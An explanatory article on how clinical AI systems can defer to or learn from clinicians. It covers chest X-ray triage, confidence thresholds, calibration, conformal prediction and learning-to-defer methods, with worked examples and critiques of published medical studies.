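# Designing clinical AI systems to defer to or learn from human professionals

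## What it means for a clinical AI to defer to, or learn from, a clinician

Clinical AI systems turn a patient's data into a diagnosis, a risk score or a treatment recommendation. Most of them work alongside a physician or another health professional, and designers can use that person's judgment in two quite different ways. They can have the system defer, which means leaving some decisions to the professional, or they can have it learn from the professional's labels, decisions and corrections.

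Chest X-rays provide a clear example of deferral. They make up around 40% of all diagnostic imaging, according to *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), and the UK has about 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. A product called ChestLink sorts each X-ray into one of two groups, which its maker, Oxipit, describes as healthy with high confidence and unable to rule out pathology with high confidence. The software issues finished reports for the first group without a radiologist looking at the X-rays, and sends the second group to a radiologist to read as usual. ChestLink has a European safety certificate for this use, but the use is currently illegal in the UK because the rules on medical radiation require a human to be the final signatory of the report.

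### Deferring and learning

A clinical AI defers when it leaves the decision on a particular case, such as how to read one X-ray, to a clinician, and it learns from clinicians when their judgment shapes the model itself.

A system can defer to clinicians without learning from them, and the reverse is also possible. For example, software could pass films to radiologists for years without updating its parameters, so their findings would never affect how it handles later films. A developer could also train a model on films that radiologists had labeled, then let it report every new film on its own.

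In *AI, Meet Human*, a survey of systems that combine human and machine decisions, Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues (2024) make much the same distinction, using the example of a dermatologist looking for melanoma. In a deferring system, each image of a skin lesion goes either to the model or to the dermatologist, and whichever gets it decides alone. In what they call learning together, the dermatologist sees an explanation of the model's classification and corrects how the model used the lesion's size, shape or color. The correction then changes how the model classifies later images. They are somewhat critical of pure deferral because neither side learns from the other, so the combined system can at best be the sum of its parts.

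Learning to defer combines the two aims, because developers use records of how the model and the human each performed to train the rule that hands over cases. The aims can also conflict. When the software reports a film alone, no radiologist reads it, so the more cases the system decides, the fewer new human readings its developers have to train on, and those readings are mostly of difficult films.

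### Four working arrangements

Hospitals can combine a model and a clinician in four basic ways, which differ mostly in whether and when the clinician sees the case.

In the *advisory* arrangement, the clinician makes every decision with advice from the AI. A radiologist, for example, views each film next to the model's finding, then accepts or rejects that finding. The model's finding alone never determines what happens to the patient, but the arrangement saves little time because the radiologist still reads every film.

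In the *deferral* arrangement, the AI decides the easy cases and passes the rest to a clinician, as ChestLink does. This is the only one of the four arrangements in which the AI handles cases differently depending on its confidence, and the only one that needs a rule for telling easy cases from hard ones.

In the *sign-off* arrangement, the AI prepares the decision and the clinician approves it before it reaches the patient. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* describes a hospital version. The software drafts a report from the film and a short patient history. A radiologist pastes the draft into the hospital's reporting system, which takes about three seconds, and edits it. The hospital's rules then require a senior physician to check and sign the report. Aidoc's First Read, a similar US product, drafts preliminary report text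 for chest X-rays. The Food and Drug Administration gave it a Breakthrough Device Designation, which speeds up review but is not an approval (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports*, 2026).

Signing off on an AI's draft takes different mental work from using its advice. A radiologist who receives advice still has to reach a conclusion, while one who signs off starts from a written conclusion and has to notice what is wrong or missing.

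In the *audit* arrangement, the AI decides and the clinician checks afterwards. The patient gets the result before any clinician checks it, so an audit mainly protects later patients. Nash and colleagues suggest one form of audit, in which radiologists read a random sample of the films that the AI called normal. Their reason is that radiology departments usually find mistakes by comparing one radiologist's report with another's, which they can't do if no radiologist writes a report. Relying on reports of harm would miss many mistakes, because people seldom report harm from medical devices.

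Official classifications cut the same ground differently. AMA's *CPT Appendix S*, part of the code set with which American physicians describe their services for billing, sorts software by what it outputs. *Assistive* software presents relevant data and leaves the interpretation to the physician. *Augmentative* software adds a new measure, such as a risk score. *Autonomous* software reaches its own interpretation, and the appendix, as revised in May 2026, divides it into three levels:

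- At Level I a clinician must accept or reject the recommendation.
- At Level II the action goes ahead unless a clinician stops it, and the software must leave a reasonable opportunity to do so.
- At Level III the software starts the action itself, and clinicians review its performance, typically over many interventions.

Level I fits advice or sign-off, and Level III is close to audit. Level II falls in between. It should be distinguished from sign-off because a decision goes ahead under Level II if a busy clinician does nothing, whereas sign-off would block it. The scale has no level for deferral, since a system that clears one patient alone and hands the next to a radiologist changes its degree of autonomy from patient to patient.

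Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol instead classify arrangements by the order of work. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* summarizes their three options: the AI goes first and the radiologist interprets, the radiologist goes first and the AI writes the report, or each case goes to the AI, the radiologist, or both, depending on what suits it. They expect hospitals to switch between these options. For example, a trauma center might let the AI go first overnight but have the doctor go first when it is teaching residents. Hospitals can combine the four arrangements just as easily. Any serious version of deferral probably also needs some auditing of the cases the AI kept.

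### Parts and measures

A deferring system has two parts. The *predictor* is the model that produces the diagnosis, score or recommendation. The *deferral rule*, also called a rejector or router, decides for each case whether to use the predictor's answer or leave the decision to a human. The two can be separate programs. *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare* (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023) describes a design in which an existing predictor gives each image a score from 0 (certainly no disease) to 1 (certainly disease), and a second model uses only that score to choose between the predictor and the clinician.

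For a case *x*, *f(x)* is the predictor's answer, *h(x)* is the clinician's answer, and *r(x)* is the deferral rule, which is 0 when the AI keeps the case and 1 when it hands the case over. The system's answer is *f(x)* when *r(x)* = 0 and *h(x)* when *r(x)* = 1. *Coverage* is the share of cases the AI decides itself, those with *r(x)* = 0, and the remainder is the deferral rate. At 100% coverage, the system is an ordinary model with no human involved. At 0%, the AI makes no mistakes but is useless, because the clinician decides every case.

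To judge whether an answer was right, researchers compare it with a *reference standard*, which *STARD 2015* (Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for reporting studies of medical tests, defines as the best available method for establishing whether the patient has the condition. For a suspected cancer, that may be a biopsy or later follow-up. For a chest X-ray, it is often other people's reading of the same film. In one evaluation of ChestLink reported by AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, two thoracic radiologists supplied the reference standard, a third came in where they disagreed, and none of them saw the AI's output. This procedure is sensible, but it treats expert opinion as the truth, so if the software spotted something real that the panel missed, it would be counted as an error.

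*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the disease whom the test correctly flags, and *specificity* is the share of patients without it whom the test correctly clears. Accuracy alone can hide a low score on either measure. If 100 patients in 1,000 have a disease and a program calls every film normal, it is 90% accurate and has perfect specificity, but its sensitivity is zero.

The *operating point*, the score above which a film counts as positive, sets the trade-off between the two measures. Lowering it catches more disease but also sends more healthy people's films to the radiologist, so in a system like ChestLink, higher sensitivity means lower coverage. Nash and colleagues think sensitivity should take priority when the AI reports alone, because nobody would be there to catch a miss. They also point out that this leads to more false alarms, which may bias the radiologist's reading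 and lead to needless tests.

Bossuyt and colleagues stress that both figures for a test vary with the setting, how patients present and which tests they have already had. For chest X-rays, what counts as a normal result also varies, because radiologists have no agreed definition of "normal". A film that is unremarkable for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease would be alarming in a healthy young adult. A developer who counts old, harmless changes as normal will also get higher coverage than one who does not.

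### A worked example with 1,000 cases

The case for deferral rests on complementarity, which *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) describes as the idea that humans and AI make different kinds of errors, so choosing between their judgments can do better than either alone. Some of the difference arises because a clinician may have facts that the model never received. Nash and colleagues give the example of a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss, who may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is normal.

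Suppose an AI and a clinician both judge the same 1,000 cases, with these (invented) results:

| | Clinician right | Clinician wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **AI right** | 840 | 60 |
| **AI wrong** | 60 | 40 |

The clinician and the AI each score 900 alone. Both are right on 840 cases, and only one is right on another 120. A perfect deferral rule would give each of those 120 cases to whichever has it right, so the pair would score 840 + 120 = 960. A rule that picks correctly in three quarters of them scores 840 + 90 = 930. A rule that picks correctly half the time, as random choice would on average, scores 840 + 60 = 900, which is no better than either alone. Below half, the pair does worse than either alone.

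No rule for choosing between the model and the clinician can help with the 40 cases in the bottom corner, because both get them wrong. Only a better model, a better clinician, or something new such as a further test could help those patients.

The split cases also determine little of the clinician's workload. The other 880 cases come out the same whoever decides them, so a perfect rule gets 960 right whether the clinician reads 60 cases or 940. A hospital short of radiologists and one worried about liability could therefore choose very different coverage and, with a perfect rule, get the same accuracy. Real rules are imperfect, so in practice coverage does affect accuracy.

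How much deferral can help here depends mostly on whether the AI and the clinician get the same cases wrong. With both scores still at 900, no deferral rule could gain anything if they failed on the same 100 cases. If their errors never coincided, perfect routing would score 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 10 cases (a tenth of a tenth of 1,000), so the 40 shared errors in the table mean that these two tend to get the same patients wrong.

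Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, prove a related point about a person who combines their own estimate with an AI's. If the person knows exactly how the AI's output relates to the truth, any new information in it is useful. Usually they don't know this, but they can still guarantee a gain if their errors and the AI's are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, provided the AI's output tracks the truth to some minimum degree. If the errors are positively correlated, the guarantee requires a better AI or a worse human, in proportion to the correlation. Byun and Wilder's model covers combining two estimates, not handing over whole cases, but in both settings we can infer very little about what a team can achieve from the separate accuracy of the human and the AI.

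### What the design has to cope with

The table assumes that the correct answers are known, but a deferral rule has to act before anyone knows them. The most obvious clue is usually the predictor's confidence, but a predictor can be confidently wrong. As Punzi and colleagues explain, standard training gives a model no option except to answer, so it doesn't learn to identify cases outside its knowledge and will give a high-confidence score to a film unlike anything in its training data. A rule that defers only low-confidence cases will not send that film to a radiologist.

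Clinicians can also make mistakes, and their time is limited. If they could check every case carefully, deferral would be pointless. Radiologists already spend most of their hours on normal films, and *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* argues that this may make them more likely to miss an abnormality. Cases that are hard for the model may be just as hard for the radiologist, so a rule that forwards every difficult film could fill the radiologist's day with cases that neither can solve.

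Handing over a case also changes how the clinician behaves. A radiologist who receives a film from such a system knows before looking at it that the software would not clear it. Some clinicians will rely on that signal too heavily (automation bias), and others will discount it. Nash and colleagues expect that with the normal films gone from the worklist, radiologists would read a higher proportion of subtle and complex ones, with more fatigue and more risk of error, and that their sense of what normal looks like might drift from lack of practice. Trainees would lose the films on which they learn to call a chest normal, which some consider harder than spotting disease. Returning some normal films to the worklist might help, but it would use up part of the time saved.

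This complicates the worked example. The clinician got 900 of the 1,000 cases right when reading them all in their ordinary mixture. They may be less accurate when they read only the cases a deferral rule selects, one after another, knowing why those cases were selected.

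## Deferring when the model is uncertain

The simplest deferral rule uses only the model's confidence in its own answer. The model gives each case a confidence score, the developer or hospital picks a threshold, and every case below it goes to a clinician. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, traces the idea to Chow's 1970 work on how a classifier should trade errors against rejected cases. Researchers now call it the reject option or selective prediction. The rule is easy to build because it needs no information about the clinicians, but this is also its main weakness.

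### Where the confidence score comes from

Most classifiers already produce a usable confidence score. A model that reads photographs of skin lesions might assign a probability of 0.85 to a benign mole, 0.10 to melanoma and 0.05 to everything else. Its confidence is the largest probability, 0.85.

A developer can also train several models for the same task and measure how far they agree. For yes-or-no questions, a common measure is the entropy of their average probability *p*:

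H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

This is 0 when all the models are certain of the same answer and reaches its maximum of 1 when *p* is 0.5. Running several models takes more computing than running one and doesn't always help. Sadib, Mukit and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification*, trained five models to judge thyroid nodules. The measure of disagreement they had chosen for deferral picked out errors less well than a score based on the largest output probability.

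Neither score reliably catches an image unlike the training data, so some methods measure how far a new image lies from the training images and defer it if the distance is too great. *Mapping the Landscape of Care Providers' Quality Assurance Approaches for AI* (Lundström and Lindvall, 2022) explains that a method that could flag every case outside a model's scope would solve much of the safety problem. It is doubtful that measuring distance can do this, since a model can also get an ordinary image wrong.

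Users can also ask a chatbot that accepts images to give a percentage confidence with its answer, which provides another score for deciding when to defer. *Answer or Defer?* (Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian et al., 2026) tested this with eight openly available models, asking each whether a slice of a brain MRI showed a tumor or other gross abnormality. On 1,206 slices from patients treated for glioma, a brain cancer, no confidence threshold kept any model's error rate to 5%, even though the researchers used the correct answers to search for thresholds. When they allowed 10% errors, the best model could answer 24.4% of the slices without deferring, and the others could answer at most 2.5%. The best model, Gemma-4-12B, gave an average confidence of 0.969 when it correctly reported a tumor and 0.970 when it wrongly reported one (averaged over these patients and healthy volunteers), so its confidence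 did not help distinguish correct tumor reports from false ones. The largest model tested has only 27 billion parameters, and stronger models may do better.

### Why calibration matters, and what it can't fix

Suppose a hospital lets the model decide every case where its confidence is at least 0.95, expecting at most 5% of those decisions to be wrong. This is reasonable only if the model is calibrated, meaning that about 95% of its answers with a confidence of 0.95 are right. To measure calibration, researchers group cases by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of cases in the group. The result is called the expected calibration error. A value of 0.17 means that confidence differs from accuracy by about 17 percentage points on average.

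*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated than older ones. It recommended a simple remedy called temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw outputs by a single number T that the developer chooses using held-out cases. With T = 3, a confidence of 95% in a yes-or-no task drops to about 73%.

However, temperature scaling doesn't change the order of cases in such a task, so wrong answers that scored as high as right ones still do. A model can even be perfectly calibrated and still be useless for deferral. For example, if 10% of patients have a disease and the model gives every patient a 10% risk, its probabilities are correct, but no threshold can separate its right answers from its wrong ones.

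Calibration also depends on where the images come from. On the dataset that Sadib and colleagues used to build their thyroid system, the calibration error was 0.014 and the rule sent 31.1% of images to a radiologist. When they ran the system with the same settings on 614 images from another dataset, the calibration error rose to 0.190 and the share sent to a radiologist rose to 83.7%, so most of the expected time saving was lost.

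### Reading a risk-coverage curve

A risk-coverage curve shows what fraction of cases a model would keep, and its error rate on them, at every possible confidence threshold. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) describes the usual method: sort the test cases by confidence, keep the top fraction, compute the error rate among the kept cases, and repeat for every fraction from a single case to all of them. The fraction kept, called coverage, goes on the horizontal axis, and the error rate, called risk, goes on the vertical.

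If a model ranks ten cases from most to least confident and gets the sixth, ninth and tenth wrong, its risk at full coverage is 30%. The risk falls to 12.5% if the model keeps the top eight cases and defers the rest, and to zero if it keeps the top five. If the confidence score were unrelated to correctness, the risk would stay at roughly 30% at every level of coverage. A hospital that tolerates 15% errors would look for the largest coverage at which the risk is below 15%, which here is 80%.

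In practice, error on the kept cases doesn't always fall steadily as coverage shrinks. Doku proves that raising the confidence threshold never lowers accuracy on the kept cases if and only if no confidence band is more accurate than the cases above it. A batch of unfamiliar images that the model gets wrong with high confidence would break that condition, and a stricter threshold would then discard correct answers while keeping those errors.

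### Conformal prediction

A curve describes the cases used to draw it and promises nothing about the next patient. Conformal prediction does come with a promise. It replaces the single answer with a set of possible diagnoses, and guarantees how often the set will contain the right one. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the standard method, to which a deferral system adds the last step:

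1. Set aside *n* cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each case as 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the true diagnosis. Bad mistakes score close to 1.
3. Choose a tolerated miss rate *a*, sort the scores, and take the ⌈(*n* + 1)(1 − *a*)⌉-th smallest as the cut-off, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With *n* = 99 and *a* = 0.1, that is 100 × 0.9, so the 90th smallest score.
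4. For a new patient, output every diagnosis whose score (1 minus its probability) is no higher than the cut-off.
5. If more than one diagnosis remains, defer.

If the 90th smallest score is 0.70, every diagnosis with a probability of at least 0.30 passes. When a lesion has a 0.92 probability of being a benign mole, only that diagnosis passes, and the AI decides. When the probabilities are 0.55 for a mole and 0.35 for melanoma, both diagnoses pass and the case goes to a dermatologist. Sometimes no diagnosis passes, for example when four diagnoses have probabilities of about 0.25 each. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) defers those cases too, because it treats them as a sign that the patient is unusual.

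The reasoning behind the guarantee is short. If the new patient comes from the same population as the 99 others, their score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, and whenever it is, the true diagnosis is in the set. The quality of the model doesn't enter into this at all. A poor model simply produces bigger sets. (Papers call this 90% "coverage" as well, which is unfortunate, because it has nothing to do with the share of cases the AI decides.)

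### What the guarantee leaves out

The 90% is an average over similar patients, so the sets can be less reliable for some groups. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) gives the example of a clinic where 95% of patients are white and 5% are black. Sets that contain the right diagnosis for 92% of the white patients and only 62% of the black patients would still meet the target. In the paper's experiment with seven kinds of skin lesion, the sets contained the right diagnosis more often than the target for harmless moles and less often for every other kind, including melanoma.

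The guarantee also does not carry over to a new hospital. Mehrtens and colleagues trained a tumor detector on tissue slides from three clinics, and the guarantee did not hold on slides from two others. It held again after they recalibrated with 1,000 images from the new clinics. A change in how common each disease is can also break the guarantee, even if the images look the same.

The average is also over all the calibration sets a hospital might have drawn, but a real hospital usually calibrates once and then treats patients for months. Kladny, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of relying on a single calibration in *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications*, using images of colon tissue and a 90% target. With ten calibration cases, 19% of the calibrations gave prediction sets that contained the right answer less than 85%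 of the time. With 200 cases, no calibration fell below 85%.

Deferral raises a worse problem, because the guarantee applies to all the sets together but the AI acts only on those with one diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a yes-or-no system could output "both" for 90% of patients and a single wrong answer for the other 10%. It would meet its 90% target while getting every automated decision wrong.

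A model's prediction sets can usually contain the right answer even when the model has no predictive skill. *A Leakage-Proof Benchmark and Conformal Selective Triage for Electrohysterogram-Based Preterm Birth Prediction* (Adetunji, 2026) tried to predict preterm birth from 300 recordings of electrical activity in the uterus, but its model did no better than chance. The model's prediction sets still contained the right answer 89.7% of the time, because 72.7% of them included both preterm and full-term birth. When a set contained only one answer, that answer was right 62.4% of the time, whereas calling every pregnancy full-term would have been right for 87% of them.

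Mehrtens and colleagues therefore recommend a different method for deferral. It uses held-out cases to choose a confidence threshold that gives a stated high probability of reaching a target accuracy on the cases the model does not defer. *ShiftGuard* (2026) credits an early algorithm of this kind to Geifman and El-Yaniv.

Such a threshold suits deferral better because it bounds the error rate on the cases that no clinician will see. It needs a lot of held-out data when the target error rate is low, and moving the model to a new hospital can break this guarantee too.

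Conformal sets are more useful when there are many possible diagnoses. *Mitigating Class-Tail Undercoverage in Medical Vision-Language Models under Clinical Shift* (2026) points out that a set containing both answers to a yes-or-no question gives a doctor no information, while a set of two out of seven skin diagnoses narrows the search. In one breast cancer case in *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), the set left open the tumor's status for HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment. This pointed the clinician to a specific further test.

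### What the model keeps and what it hands over

Two studies from 2026 examined which cases a confidence rule defers. Kiani Kalejahi, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains*, trained five copies of a standard image classifier to tell abnormal from normal images of the digestive tract, and deferred the images whose predictions had the highest entropy. To make the test hard, they trained the models on 837 images of one resolution and tested them on 5,909 images of other resolutions, a rough stand-in for a change of equipment. Accuracy was 68.3% on this test, compared with about 97% when training and test images came from the same random mix.

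| Coverage | Images kept | Images deferred | Accuracy on kept images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5,909 | 0 | 0.683 |
| 75% | 4,432 | 1,477 | 0.727 |
| 50% | 2,954 | 2,955 | 0.775 |
| 25% | 1,477 | 4,432 | 0.852 |

Accuracy was 0.852 on the most confident quarter of images, but most of the errors were missed abnormalities. Specificity was 0.985 and sensitivity only 0.611, so the system missed 39% of the abnormal images it did not defer. These rates imply about 220 mistakes on the 1,477 images, about 200 of them missed abnormalities. Sensitivity was even lower at full coverage, where the paper gives it as both 0.417 and 0.461.

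The same arithmetic suggests that around 18% of the images the system confidently called normal were abnormal, although Kiani Kalejahi and colleagues conclude that the rule reliably picks out confident normal cases. The system was right much more often when it called an image abnormal, about 96% of the time. Temperature scaling, with T at about 3, cut the calibration error from 0.172 to about 0.04 but made the models no better at telling normal from abnormal. Using five models also added little, since a single model's confidence gave 0.843 at the same coverage.

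Kutlu, Çolak and Akbulut (2026), in *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma*, trained three types of model to outline liver tumors on CT scans. They used data from 103 patients with treated liver cancer for training and 118 scans from other hospitals for testing. Their main measure was the Dice score, which rates the overlap between the model's outline and an expert's from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). The best model averaged 0.366 and missed the tumor completely in 28.8% of scans. When it deferred the 30% of scans on which it was least confident, its average on the rest rose to 0.516 and its rate of complete misses fell to 7.2%. This was close to the best possible average at that deferral rate, 0.521, which would have required deferring exactly the scans with the lowest Dice scores.

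Deferral raised the average largely by removing scans with small tumors. The 35 deferred scans had a median tumor volume of 1.9 mL, compared with 27 mL for the 83 that the model kept. The model had outlined nothing in 22 of the 35, and discarding those 22 alone would have raised the average to 0.450. The model probably struggled with small tumors because only 1.9% of patients in the training data had less than 5 mL of tumor, compared with 31.4% in the test data. Deferral passed these scans to a radiologist, usually with no useful outline to start from, and did not make the model better at small tumors.

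How well the rule worked also depended heavily on the model. On scans where one of the three, a transformer called SwinUNETR, missed the tumor completely, its highest tumor probability still averaged 0.977. Deferring half the scans brought its Dice score to only 0.392. Averaging the three models' outputs never beat the best single model. All three tended to fail on the same scans, which makes agreement between them weak evidence that they are right.

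Reported accuracy rose in both studies because the deferral rule excluded hard cases from the calculation. In the endoscopy test, by the same rough calculation, about four-fifths of the abnormal images went to humans. A hospital considering such a system should ask what share of the disease the AI will detect, as well as how accurate it is on the cases it does not defer.

### Whether the clinician would do better

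This design's central flaw is that it compares the model's confidence with a fixed number and ignores how well the clinician would do on the same case. Suppose a clinician has time for only one of two patients. The model has a 60% chance of being right about the first and a 90% chance for the second, while the clinician's chances are 55% and 99%. A confidence threshold would send the first patient to the clinician, for an expected 0.55 + 0.90 = 1.45 correct decisions. Sending the second instead would give 0.60 + 0.99 = 1.59.

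Doctors may also struggle with the cases a model defers. The endoscopy models were least certain about early ulcerative colitis, which experts also grade inconsistently, and neither study measured how doctors did on the deferred cases. Deferral may also make doctors less accurate. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians who learned that a model had abstained missed more diagnoses than they did with no model. To send each case to whoever is more likely to get it right, a deferral rule needs a record of the clinician's decisions as well as the model's.

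## Learning to defer from the clinician's record

*Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) introduced learning to defer, which trains the deferral rule on the past decisions of both the model and the clinician. In its example, a model is bad at recognizing melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the model's confidence would pass those cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide despite its uncertainty. For diseases the doctor knows well, the model should defer more readily than its confidence would suggest.

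### The best possible rule

Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method the mathematical form that much of the later work uses. They score the model and the clinician as one system. As before, *f(x)* is the model's answer, *h(x)* is the clinician's, and *r(x)* is 1 if the rule defers the case and 0 if it doesn't. With *y* as the correct answer, the system loss is the average over all cases of

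(1 − *r(x)*) · 1{*f(x)* ≠ *y*} + *r(x)* · (1{*h(x)* ≠ *y*} + *c*)

where 1{ } equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 if it is false. A case that the model keeps costs 1 if the model is wrong and nothing if it is right. A deferred case costs 1 if the clinician is wrong, plus a fixed charge *c* for the clinician's time. With *c* = 0.05, 20 deferrals cost as much as one error.

The best rule follows from considering one patient at a time. Let *p* be the probability that the model's top diagnosis is right, and *q* the probability that the clinician would be right about a patient with this data. Keeping the case has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, and deferring it has an expected cost of 1 − *q* + *c*. Deferring is cheaper when 1 − *q* + *c* < 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

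*q* − *c* > *p*

Here is how that rule compares with a plain confidence threshold of 0.85 on two patients, with *c* = 0.05:

| | Model (*p*) | Clinician (*q*) | *q* − *c* | Best rule | 0.85 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 | Model decides | Clinician decides |
| Patient B | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.92 | Clinician decides | Model decides |

Both rules defer to the clinician once. The threshold rule is expected to get 0.70 + 0.90 = 1.60 decisions right, and the best rule is expected to get 0.80 + 0.97 = 1.77.

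Sometimes the threshold works just as well. If a clinician is right 90% of the time regardless of the case, *q* − *c* is always 0.85, and the best rule is the 0.85 threshold. Madras and colleagues prove a general version of this. The clinician's record is therefore useful for more than setting the threshold only if the clinician's accuracy varies from case to case in a way that the patient's data can predict.

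The comparison also needs *p* and *q* to be on the same scale. A hospital can compensate for an overconfident model by raising a simple confidence threshold, but under this rule an inflated *p* makes the model keep cases that should go to the clinician.

### Training the rule

The system loss is hard to minimize directly because neural networks learn by following the slope of the loss, and this loss has almost none. It counts mistakes, so a small change in the parameters usually leaves it the same and occasionally makes it jump when a case flips from right to wrong. The predictor and the deferral rule also depend on each other, since the predictor most needs to be right on the cases that the rule does not defer to the clinician.

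Researchers therefore minimize a *surrogate*, a smoother loss that leads to the same decisions. Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate treats "defer" as one more diagnosis. A network for *K* diagnoses gets *K* + 1 outputs, which a standard formula turns into positive shares that add up to 1. If *s(y)* is the share on the correct diagnosis and *s(defer)* is the share on deferring, the loss for one case is

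−log *s(y)* − 1{*h(x)* = *y*} · log *s(defer)*

The first term is the ordinary training loss for a classifier, and it shrinks as the share on the correct diagnosis grows. The second term shrinks as the share on deferring grows, but it counts only if the clinician got the case right. When the clinician was wrong, training therefore raises only the share on the correct diagnosis and lowers the others. When the clinician was right, each term pushes down the share that the other pushes up.

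Over many similar cases, the top diagnosis settles at a share of *p*/(1 + *q*) and deferring at *q*/(1 + *q*). The denominators are the same, so the larger share shows who is more likely to be right. For patient A, the shares are 0.47 for the diagnosis and 0.41 for deferring, so the model decides. For patient B, they are 0.46 and 0.49, so the case goes to the clinician. This version leaves out the charge *c*. To control the clinician's workload in their X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag ranked cases by how far the defer output exceeded the output for the top diagnosis, then deferred from the top of the list until they reached their target coverage.

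They also added a weight, α, that multiplies the first term whenever the clinician was right. A low α makes training focus less on cases the clinician gets right and more on the others. This helps most when the model is too simple to predict well on every case. In a simulation with linear models, setting α to zero gave accuracy 6.39 percentage points higher on average than a method that trains one model to diagnose and another to predict whether the expert is right, then compares their confidence. However, a specialized model gives poor advice on the cases it defers, and it can't take them over if the clinician is away.

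Mozannar and Sontag prove that minimizing their surrogate yields the best rule, but the proof assumes that the network can represent any function. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) studied linear models, which separate cases with a single straight boundary. They proved that finding a good linear predictor and linear deferral rule together is NP-hard, even when an error-free pair exists. If a widely held belief in computer science is true, no efficient method can always find a pair with an error rate even slightly below 50%. The equivalent problem without deferral is easy. In a synthetic test where an error-free pair existed, Mozannar and Sontag's surrogate and the other existing methods all failed to find a good pair.

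This is a worst-case result, and hospital data may not be this awkward. Mozannar and colleagues offer two ways around it. One is an exact search, which is practical only for moderately sized datasets but lets the user set a firm limit on deferrals. The other is a new surrogate that finds the perfect pair in such cases if training gets its loss low enough.

### Results on medical data

Most of the medical evidence for learning to defer comes from simulated clinicians. Madras and colleagues used insurance records to predict whether patients had other serious conditions. Their "doctor" was a second model with extra information, and they flipped 30% of its answers for men. The trained deferral rule correctly sent this doctor more of the women's cases and fewer of the men's.

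Mozannar and Sontag simulated a radiologist who was always right about chest X-rays that showed a support device and right 70% of the time about the rest. They measured performance by AUROC, which describes how well a system ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Across five findings, their method's best AUROC was 0.016 to 0.043 higher than that of a system that modeled the diagnosis and the radiologist separately. Deferring whenever the model's confidence fell below a threshold did worst. Because most X-rays were negative for any given finding, the model was so confident in its negative answers that it never deferred one, even when it had missed disease. The simulation rather favors their method, because it builds in the kind of variation in the radiologist's accuracy that learning to defer is meant to exploit.

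Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, reported a much larger improvement. They trained 50 networks for each diagnosis, then gave the networks' 50 probabilities and two measures of uncertainty to another network, which either chose a diagnosis or deferred. For pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs), this network deferred 36% of patients, while standard learning to defer had to defer 69% to reach the same F1 score of 0.96. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive calls that are right.

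This result is limited evidence about clinicians because the F1 score covers only the patients whom the system kept, and because the training used a constant penalty for deferring and no clinician's answers. By the argument above, a constant penalty leads to a rule based on the model's confidence alone. Liu and colleagues found a better way to measure that confidence, but their system could not learn when a doctor would do better. They give the lack of public datasets with several experts' diagnoses as the main reason.

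Methods with equal F1 scores can also differ in important ways. For pneumothorax (a collapsed lung), both methods scored 0.84, with deferral rates of 75% and 51%. But on the patients it didn't defer, the standard method had a sensitivity of only 0.42, compared with 0.85 for the new one. A sensitivity of 0.42 can't produce an F1 above 0.60 for detecting disease, so the published scores were probably for identifying healthy patients.

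In *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, Sun, Strong and Noble (2026) used radiologists' real readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI help. Different radiologists had read different X-rays, so Sun and colleagues pooled the readings into one composite reader. The AI alone was 92.0% accurate and the composite reader was 91.9% accurate. Standard learning to defer also reached 92.0%, so it did not improve on the AI alone.

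They then gave the rule a third option, to defer to radiologists who could see the AI's output. Accuracy rose substantially, to 97.5%, with a deferral rate of 38.2%. But the rule did equally well when its only input was the name of the finding. It had apparently learned which kinds of finding to send to whom rather than which films were difficult, and a hospital could do the same with a fixed list.

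### The records a hospital would need

Standard learning to defer needs both the clinician's answer and the correct answer for every training case. Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making*, point out that this makes a deployed system hard to update, because clinicians no longer read the cases the model doesn't defer to them.

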